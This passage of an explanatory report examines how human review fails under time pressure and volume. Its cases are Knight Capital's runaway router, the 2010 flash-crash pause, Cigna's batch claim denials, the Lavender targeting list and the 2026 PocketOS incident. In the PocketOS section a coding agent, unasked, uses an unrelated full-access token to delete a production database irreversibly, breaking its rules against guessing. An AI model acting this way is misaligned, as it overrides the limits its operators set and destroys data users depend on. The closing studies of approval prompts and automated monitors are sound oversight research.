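Knight's unintended trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the trades made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some investors got worse prices than they should have and others got better ones. The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Eleven months later, the firm merged with a competitor, GETCO.

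### Why 45 minutes was not enough

In the 1984 example, the analysts expected the reactor crew to succeed almost every time. Knight's staff had 34 times as long, but unlike the crew, they had no clear alarm or practised response.

At about 8:01 a.m., an internal system began sending automatic emails about other orders, which were meant for trading before the official opening. The emails named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them to a group of Knight's staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Counting from the first email, which was a usable warning, Knight had almost an hour and a half to act before the router made its first bad trade.

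The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the whole episode by including those emails in its monitoring. Their importance is easier to see in hindsight, since a reader would have had to pick them out from routine messages and know that Power Peg was code the firm had abandoned nine years earlier. Nobody used the emails after the opening either, although they contained the name of the fault that engineers were searching for.

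Knight's monitoring tool gave staff little help. Unmatched trades went into a holding account with a $2 million limit, but the tool did not display the limit or raise an alarm when the account passed it, so staff had to know the figure already. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports that morning were inaccurate. Staff could see that the account was growing but could not quickly tell why, because it held positions from several sources.

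Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, and its technology team had to look for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg, and incoming orders with the reused flag now started it there too.

The attempted repair made sense if the new code was to blame, a reasonable suspicion on its first day. But the time people need to understand a failure depends on what they plan to do about it. Staff had to find the cause to fix the router, but to disconnect it they only needed to know that it was trading wildly, which they could see at the opening.

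The router carried at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, and disconnecting it would have disrupted service to the customers relying on it. An engineer without clear authority might reasonably hesitate to do so. The SEC said Knight should have told its technology staff in advance when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

The loss of oversight was structural, as in the Mars landing, but its causes would have been easy to remove. A second technician could have found the missed server, and a test in 2005 could have exposed the missing count.

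### Checks before an order leaves the firm

Regulators require machines to check orders against preset limits before they reach the market, and do not expect people to approve each one. In the United States, the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), requires a broker's controls to reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold, orders with an abnormal price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

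The SEC adopted this rule in November 2010, and it was in force when Knight's router went wrong. Knight had reviewed its own compliance and concluded that it met the rule. Its reviewers listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate that the firm had "processes" to comply, which is not what the rule requires. The SEC accepted that the wording was a mistake.

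An earlier, smaller accident in October 2011 cost Knight nearly $7.5 million, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight fixed that problem without considering whether other systems could send bad orders. In 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges. The case was the agency's first enforcement action under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

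European rules are more specific about what people must be able to do when something goes wrong. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. Firms must be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader or client behind it, which Knight's staff could not quickly do. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor trading in real time, with alerts arriving within five seconds.

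At Knight's average rate, five seconds would have meant about 7,400 trades and a loss of $850,000, less than a five-hundredth of what the firm lost. A kill function cancels only orders that have not yet become trades. Most of Knight's damage was in completed trades, so staff would also have had to stop the router from sending more orders. The regulation covers this in a separate requirement that firms have a way to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market.

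The European requirement most relevant to Knight's fault is an automatic throttle. When a strategy has run a preset number of times in a row, the system must switch itself off until a designated person turns it back on. People are on the loop until the strategy reaches that limit, and then in the loop, because trading can't resume without them. Such a throttle could have stopped Power Peg without anyone first working out what it was.

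### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

A broker's controls cover only its own orders, so exchanges can also halt trading across the whole market. The flash crash of 6 May 2010, two years before Knight's accident, tested this safeguard.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) combines trading records with the official report on the afternoon of the crash. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as the market grew more frantic and volume rose. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second, made the fall worse by selling ahead of slower participants, though they did not start it.

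The E-mini fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the contract trades, then paused trading for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not match any of them. When trading resumed, prices steadied, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

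CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause gave traders time to supply the missing orders and led to the recovery that followed. It had an interest in saying so, but Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend wider use of short pauses, followed by an orderly reopening. The timing of the recovery supports this view. However, the software pauses trading only when a market is close to collapse, so prices might have partly recovered anyway, and one afternoon is too little evidence to tell.

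Five seconds is too short for most people to work out why a market is falling. The pause probably helped mainly by interrupting the chain of sales and giving other programs time to place buy orders. People had used their judgement much earlier, when they designed the trigger. The pause also did not remove the original cause, since the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

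A halt is safer in a market than in air defence because it stops the price from moving, although people who urgently need to sell have to wait. But it has to cover every place where the price can fall. The halt applied only to the E-mini, and many individual shares continued to drop. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

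The SEC extended the idea to individual shares that June. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the new rules required all American exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. That pause gives a person enough time to notice an absurd price and question it. Regulators are still filling gaps in these protections, and on 5 August 2026 the SEC approved temporary price bands for overnight trading.

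Trading halts would have been a poor defence against Knight's malfunction. Exchanges halt a stock when its price moves sharply, such as by 10% in five minutes, but a broker trading badly in 154 stocks at once can lose a fortune without moving every one of them that much.

### What preset limits catch and miss

An automatic limit on the firm's unwanted positions would have worked much better. Knight had a $2 million limit on the holding account but had not connected it to any system that could block orders, though it already had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies.

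The positions grew to about $6.65 billion in total, an average of $148 million a minute. The table shows when limits of different sizes would have stopped the router, assuming the positions grew steadily and the loss grew in proportion to them.

| Automatic limit | Time until the router stops | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Under 1 second | $140,000 |
| $200 million | 81 seconds | $14 million |
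| $1 billion | Nearly 7 minutes | $69 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

Even a limit a hundred times Knight's own $2 million would have prevented 97% of the loss if it had stopped trading automatically. The automatic stop matters more than the exact limit. A hard stop at $2 million might have interrupted trading on ordinary days, because the holding account also received positions from other sources.

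Checks on single orders would have missed the fault almost completely. Knight's trades averaged about 99 shares each, so every child order may have looked normal in size. Knight had a price check, but it blocked only orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market, and it did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The fault was visible only in the total size of the child orders, which exceeded that of the parent order.

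The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explains in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that limits on child orders are not enough on their own. To avoid loops, firms should also compare the running total with the parent order. This is sound advice, and Knight's trading in 2012 had already shown the need for it.

Limits also do little to stop orders that somebody intends. The mutual fund in 2010 wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, and its program did so. A check for mistaken size might well have allowed the order, but a rule to stop selling below a certain price would have interrupted it. Exchanges also need trading halts, because a market can fall when many firms sell at once, even if each stays within its own limits.

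In both the United States and the EU, trading firms largely set their own limits. A firm earns money from trading and may not want limits that get in the way, though it also bears the first losses. ESMA wants risk and compliance staff to help set the limits. It distinguishes soft blocks, which are warnings that a trader may override, from hard blocks, which traders must not be able to override themselves or evade by splitting an order into smaller ones.

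American brokers must keep their financial limits under their own "direct and exclusive control". The *Market Access Rule* guidance from FINRA, which oversees these brokers, lists firms that fell short. Some had set unreasonable thresholds, and others had let a trading venue set the thresholds for them. After a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, worked with national regulators to examine firms' controls. It found that most firms had controls, but that the firms' practices were "not always robust".

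### Regulators on AI in trading

Some firms now use AI, including generative AI, to decide what to trade. According to ESMA, a conventional algorithm then turns the AI's signals into orders, often with no human intervention. The EU's trading rules do not mention AI specifically. In a briefing it describes as non-binding, ESMA (2026) applies the existing controls to AI and tells firms to take the AI's signals into account when they set their limits.

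A good argument for this approach is that a limit on a firm's total position works the same way whether an order came from a neural network or from forgotten code, because the check does not depend on the reason for the order. ESMA's main worry about AI is that a firm may adjust a model in many small steps, none of which seems to need a new test, until the model behaves quite differently from the version the firm tested. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a model, and expects them to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

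Knight lost about $10 million a minute while its engineers searched for a fault in ordinary code. A fault in a neural network could take longer to find, and explaining a model is much harder during such losses than in an annual review. Firms that trade with AI therefore have a greater need for limits and shutdown procedures that work before anyone has found the fault.

The EU's AI Act requires stop functions in high-risk AI systems, but ESMA notes that the Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk. The list of high-risk uses comes up for review every year. For now, the duty to have a kill function in trading comes from the 2017 regulation.

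In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*, Atkins (2026) called human involvement imperative at every stage of the US agency's own AI-assisted risk assessments, because an algorithm can find an anomaly but cannot assess intent. The SEC can meet that standard because its investigations leave time for a person to think. A broker's router sends orders too quickly for someone to approve each one, so the standard does not settle whether brokers' controls are adequate for AI. ESMA has not declared them adequate either, and it found that some firms' existing controls are weak, which is a reason for doubt whatever kind of software sends the orders.

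## Reviews that last seconds: insurance denials and military target lists

An insurer can take a week to decide whether to pay for a blood test that a laboratory has already done, while a Patriot crew or a trading firm does not have that much time. But slow decisions can still fail the workload condition if there are too many of them. This is the central issue in two disputes, one over medical bills in the United States and the other over bombing targets in Gaza.

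### How Cigna denied claims in batches

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, an insurer that covers or administers health plans for 18 million people. According to the records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

In many states, an insurer can't reject a claim on medical grounds until one of its staff doctors, called a medical director, has reviewed it. Normally a nurse screens the claim before the medical director decides. Former executives said processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars. For a cheap test, Cigna spent less by paying the bill.

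Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna brought in to find savings, got round this with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". His team listed the tests and treatments that Cigna would accept for particular illnesses. A computer compares each claim with the list. If the treatment matches the diagnosis, Cigna can pay automatically. If it doesn't, the claim goes to a medical director, who signs off denials electronically in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 denials took ten seconds.

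At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks' work for one person. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or full-time work for about 72 doctors over the two months. Most claims may have received even less than the 1.2-second average. If the directors had spent two minutes on one claim in every hundred, those claims would have taken all 100 hours, leaving no time for the rest. The busiest director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which at five minutes each would have been full-time work for 29 people.

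One of the denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose physician had ordered a $350 blood test for his bone pain. The test found a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna called the test "not medically necessary". Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor cited his records and upheld the denial because he had no previously documented deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor apparently did look at the case and still got it wrong, so giving reviewers more time would not have prevented every bad denial.

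### What a longer look would have cost

According to a 2014 company presentation, Cigna was considering adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. Until then, it had paid for every such test without review. Cigna expected the change to let it deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or $135 per denied claim. A full review of each claim, at a few hundred dollars, would have cost more than it saved.

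Cigna added the test to the list, although a short review of each claim would have preserved most of the savings. Five minutes per claim comes to about 1,480 hours a year. At an assumed $200 an hour for a doctor's time, that would cost about $300,000 and leave Cigna more than $2 million ahead. The savings would shrink further only if the doctors found claims that Cigna ought to pay, which is the purpose of a review.

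Muney told ProPublica that manually reviewing every rejection would be an "administrative hassle" and would require hiring many more medical directors. He also argued that the list kept Cigna from paying for useless or even harmful care, and that everybody gains when health care costs less.

### Cigna's defence

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built PxDx to pay routine claims faster. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, did not believe that explanation because the company had already been paying those claims.

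Cigna gave a fuller defence in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit over PxDx. Cigna says its medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial, and that they can and do reverse denials on appeal when they get evidence that the treatment was necessary. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no other figure there. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it for "high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments".

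A better argument for PxDx than speed is that its list is a kind of preset limit, with the human judgement already in it. If doctors decide carefully, in advance, which treatments suit which illnesses, then comparing a claim with their list is clerical work, and a second doctor's five minutes may add little. This argument is convincing for a claim with a missing code but much less so for medical necessity, which depends on facts about the patient that are in the file nobody opens. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims reaching them lacked even the patient's gender. Medicare and Medicaid, the big public insurance programmes, also block wrongly coded claims automatically, but their system does not reject payment on medical grounds.

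### The law on who may deny a claim

California's Health and Safety Code allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issues, to deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. The state's insurance regulations also require a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of each claim. Maryland expects insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible with each case, and its insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying.

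Patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case go ahead. Cigna had promised in its plans that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna read this to allow an algorithm to decide as long as a director pushed the button. Judge Dale Drozd held that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language. He also rejected Cigna's argument under the California statute, observing that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

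The word "allegedly" matters because Drozd did not find that the reviews really lasted 1.2 seconds. At that stage, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. Drozd also ruled for Cigna on several points. He threw out the claim for unpaid benefits and found no real dispute that three of the six plaintiffs had never had a claim go through PxDx.

The case has moved slowly since. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two plaintiffs remained in August 2026 and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. On 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share witnesses.

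The California statute sets no minimum time for a review, so a very short review is not unlawful in itself. But it is strong evidence that the doctor did not make the decision.

### What appeals can and cannot show

Few people appeal, so wrong denials that a worthless review lets through may go undetected. Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would challenge a PxDx denial, and Howrigon said that from a cost perspective it made sense for an insurer to deny everything and see which denials were challenged.

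Members of Congress who questioned Cigna about PxDx in 2023 pointed to the company's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for people on Medicare. ProPublica reported that patients in those plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance, and that about 80% of the appeals succeeded. Cigna therefore reversed at least 16% of all those refusals. The other refusals may have been right or wrong. These figures don't directly measure PxDx, which handles bills for treatment that patients have already had.

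The minimum error rate implied by successful appeals is much lower in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large insurer. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* explains that the company's nH Predict software estimates how many days of care a patient should need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appeals against the resulting denials succeeded, and people now quote this as a 90% error rate. But only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 1,000 denials, that makes two appeals and roughly two reversals, with no information about the other 998. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. A reversal can also rest on records that the first reviewer never received.

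Internal documents show that the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the software set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to each patient, an employee who added even one day to such a stay would have risked discipline, however long they spent reviewing the file.

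### Lavender

Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and abducting 240. In the war that followed, the Israeli army relied on an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). The magazine and its partner, Local Call, based their report on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

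According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from surveillance data, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the system had marked 37,000 people.

In earlier wars the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and officers put together a detailed case against each one. After 7 October it decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever their rank. The list grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands, too many for officers to prepare a detailed case against each. In a 2021 book, the head of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, had called people a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, and recommended a machine that could produce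 thousands of targets.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then approved general use of the lists. From then on, the officers said, they did not have to look at the underlying intelligence on a suspected junior militant and only had to confirm that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target and said that he had "zero added value as a human". A separate check estimated how many civilians the strike would kill. Two of the officers said that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant, and the strikes usually came at night, when families were at home.

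With an error rate of 10%, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would not have been militants. If the sample had 300 people in it (the report gives only "several hundred"), the true figure could be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000 through sampling error alone. One officer said that on days when targets ran short, commanders shouted for more and the army lowered the threshold. Lavender then began to pick up police officers and civil defence workers. This is a worse problem than sampling error, because a sample drawn at one threshold doesn't measure the error rate at a lower one. The real rate may well have been higher than 10% when the list was longest.

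The check on the target's sex could catch very few of these mistakes. Lavender sometimes marked a man because he shared a name with a militant or because a militant had given him a phone, and a man marked for either reason would pass the check.

### What the military denies and what is established

The Israeli military (IDF) told The Guardian that the system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and officers to weigh the expected military advantage against the harm to civilians every time. It rejected outright any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. The statement gives no figures for how long analysts spend on a target or how many they turn down.

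Much of this is compatible with the officers' account, since the IDF describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the two accounts partly consistent, and identifies the main issue as what happens after the machine's initial analysis.

The accounts do conflict on whether the IDF uses AI to predict who is a militant. The IDF says it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But +972 Magazine obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. His team ranked the results and chose a threshold. He said people make the final decisions, but the software he described sounds very much like a system for predicting who is a militant.

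The military has openly said that it uses AI to help choose targets. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports what it said about a different system, the Gospel, which marks buildings rather than people. By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, over 300 a day, though that total includes strikes of every kind. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes a November 2023 statement in which the IDF acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets".

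No outside source has confirmed the 37,000, the 10% or the 20 seconds. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the officers' claims, and The Guardian's report drew on the same interviews, so it is not an independent source. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. The accounts of six officers with first-hand experience are still substantial evidence, and the lecture supports part of what they said. The evidence on Cigna is stronger because it includes the company's own records of how many claims each doctor denied.

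### A structural loss or a decision to do without review?

Reviewers could physically have taken longer in both cases. Cigna's bills were for treatment that patients had already received. Lavender's targets are less clear-cut, because a strike on a person at home has to happen while the person is there, and another program alerted the army when a marked person came home. But officers could have decided days earlier whether that person was a militant.

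The table compares the hours involved. The Lavender column assumes that officers checked everyone on the list at the pace one of them described, which may not be true.

| | Cigna, two months of 2022 | Lavender, at its peak |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 300,000 | 37,000 |
| Reported time for each | 1.2 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Total at that pace | 100 hours | 206 hours |
| Total at five minutes each | 25,000 hours | 3,083 hours |
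| Total at one hour each | 300,000 hours | 37,000 hours |

Twenty analysts working 60-hour weeks could have spent five minutes on each person on Lavender's list in under three weeks. Five minutes is not much for a decision to kill someone, but a hundred analysts could have spent an hour on each person in about six weeks. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each check said he did "dozens" a day. Fifty would have taken him about 17 minutes. He may have had plenty of other work, but a lack of time does not by itself explain why the checks were so short, and the rule he was following required nothing more.

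Another officer defended the rule, saying that nobody in a war has time to build a case against every junior fighter, so the army accepts the machine's margin of error. Delay does harm when the people on the list are fighting, and the officer who described the pressure for targets trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But the error rate came from a single sample, and checking a sample works best for decisions that people can undo. The army could not correct a mistaken strike the way Cigna could pay van Terheyden seven months late.

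The reviewers were not trying to evade oversight. A medical director with 121,000 denials to sign, or an officer whose orders call for one check, has lost the chance to review cases because of how other people set up the work. It is harder to say that those other people were not trying to evade oversight. Muney said openly that no doctor or nurse reviews the PxDx denials. Some Cigna executives doubted that such fast denials were legal, but went ahead after the company's lawyers approved the idea. If the officers are right about Lavender, the army dropped the requirement for individual checks on a particular date, after looking at a sample. These were decisions to do without review. Cigna still kept the doctor's signature on the letter, which made it look to patients as if a doctor had considered their case.

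Calling something a decision requires evidence of what managers knew and wanted, and staffing plans are the most direct evidence. A manager who expects 300,000 denials and schedules 100 hours to review them has decided how much review to provide, whatever the policy manual requires. If the manager planned for 30,000 denials and got 300,000, the problem is structural, at least until the next staffing plan. Cigna's estimate for the nerve test suggests that the company forecast its denials quite precisely.

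Pressure to work quickly is a second kind of evidence. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. The scorecard was not a quota, and many employers count output. It would be stronger evidence if Cigna never measured whether the denials were correct. The shouted demands for more targets in Gaza, if they happened, are closer to a quota, and so is UnitedHealth's 1% target.

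An override rate, the share of a machine's proposals that reviewers reject, is useful only alongside the machine's error rate. If reviewers reject almost nothing, they may not be checking carefully, or the machine may be almost always right. But if a machine is known to be wrong about 100 people in every 1,000 and reviewers reject 20, then 80 errors get through even if all 20 rejections are correct. The army had an error rate for Lavender and could have made this comparison. ProPublica could not establish how many claims PxDx paid, how many it sent to doctors for denial, or how many of those denials the doctors refused to sign.

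An organisation could test whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some in the queue. An insurer could add denials of claims that independent doctors have already judged payable, and a military could add invented target files that could not lead to a real strike. A reviewer who catches at least half of all errors has less than one chance in a thousand of missing ten in a row. The same test would work on engineers who click through a software agent's approval prompts, and it doesn't require knowing what anyone intended.

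## The coding agent that deleted a company's database, 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds. Nobody at PocketOS could have stopped the command once the agent had sent it, whereas Cigna's doctors could have spent longer on each claim.

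### One command

The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers try out changes, when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the company's data.

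The agent needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, to delete the volume. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. The agent used the token to delete the volume with a single command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send Railway instructions. The volume held the production data that the rental firms were using, and deleting it also deleted the backups.

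When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards and on request. The agent also quoted its rules. One forbade guessing, and the agent broke it outright. Another forbade destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The agent broke the purpose of that rule but not its wording, because a call to Railway is not a git command.

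### Four missing barriers

Four ordinary precautions were absent or out of reach that afternoon, and any of them might have prevented the loss or shortened it.

The token should have allowed less access. Crane complains that every Railway token effectively has full control. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that this one had the widest access available. He concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion. But PocketOS wanted a token for managing domains, and none of the tokens he lists restricts its holder to one kind of operation. Only Railway's login system for outside apps offers permissions that specific.

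The API also did not require confirmation. Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. But an agent can also type the name, and a separate approval helps only if the agent cannot use the account through which it is given. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a study of a financial technology start-up that required someone other than the author to approve each change to its main code. Of 263 changes, 71 were accepted solely on an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

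A volume deleted through Railway's website could be recovered for 48 hours, but the API deleted volumes at once. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had come to rely on the API carrying out their commands immediately.

The backups that PocketOS could see were stored on the volume they were supposed to protect. Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups, though Crane thinks the warning was buried. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, but customers did not control them.

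On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume with the same API command. According to the customer's post on Railway's help forum, *PostgresSQL Volume lost - urgent* (2026), the database would not start because two volumes were attached in the same place, and the customer was trying to remove one of them. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website.

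### Whether the data came back

PocketOS got its data back, although several accounts still say otherwise. When Crane wrote his post, the newest backup he could restore was three months old, and after more than 30 hours Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) therefore called the loss irretrievable. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the recovery took two days.

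The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, still lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. The 30 hours seem to come from how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote. By then he had customers running again on the old backup, with three months of data missing. Crane confirmed the recovery in his message, but only Railway says it was complete.

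The loss was temporary, but it still did harm. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay on website deletions to deletions made through its API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, advertised guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments. Computing reports that many people on X blamed PocketOS at least as much, for giving an agent access to live data.

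### The agent or the design

PocketOS would have kept its database if the agent had stopped to ask about the mismatch, or if the token's permissions had been narrower. A 48-hour delay would have let Crane undo the deletion. The agent's conduct and the design were both necessary for what happened, but the design explains more of it.

The customer on 13 April apparently made the mistake without any agent, and lost a production volume in the same way. An agent's disobedience cannot explain that case. Agents also make mistakes at some rate, and companies run them repeatedly. If one session in 10,000 ends in a destructive guess, a company that runs 50 sessions a day should expect one about every 200 days. A better model makes such guesses rarer, but the damage from each one depends on the tokens, delays and backups in place.

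The agent got past an obstacle by using access that nobody had given it for that purpose. This is a step towards deliberate circumvention, in which a person or an AI acts to disable or evade oversight. But nothing in Crane's account suggests that it tried to hide its actions or disable a check, and there was no check on Railway's side to disable. Oversight was lost because of how the system was designed, and this allowed the agent's bad guess to cause damage.

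Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which was far too slow for a nine-second window but would have used only about 0.3% of a 48-hour one.

The one earlier chance to intervene was before the command ran. Cursor advises users to have a person approve privileged operations, and an approval prompt would have given that person as long as they liked to review the command. Crane does not say whether his settings required one. The person would have seen the word "volumeDelete" and a long string of characters identifying the volume, but nothing showing that it held production data.

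### Asking a person every time

The best measurements of such prompts come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code still asked by default before every file change and shell command when Anthropic launched an alternative in March 2026, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that users approved 93% of the prompts. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

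Those rates are weak evidence by themselves, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. So Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring, and once in each session replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic ran the same commands past its auto mode, in which a second AI model checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The overlap between the testers' refusals and auto mode's blocks can be calculated from the published totals.

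| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of them, about 5% (right-hand column). They caught a smaller share of these than of the other dangerous commands, so the testers and auto mode tended to miss the same ones. Requiring both to approve every action would have stopped 89.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

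Anthropic wants customers to use auto mode. The testers were also working in an artificial environment where a mistake could not hurt them, and people probably take more care with their own company's data. But that extra care would have to improve their performance more than sixfold to close the gap.

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third wrote standing rules in advance. Yan's figures imply that the first group blocked about 60% of the overreach, compared with roughly 54% for the automated reviewer and 40% for the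 rules.

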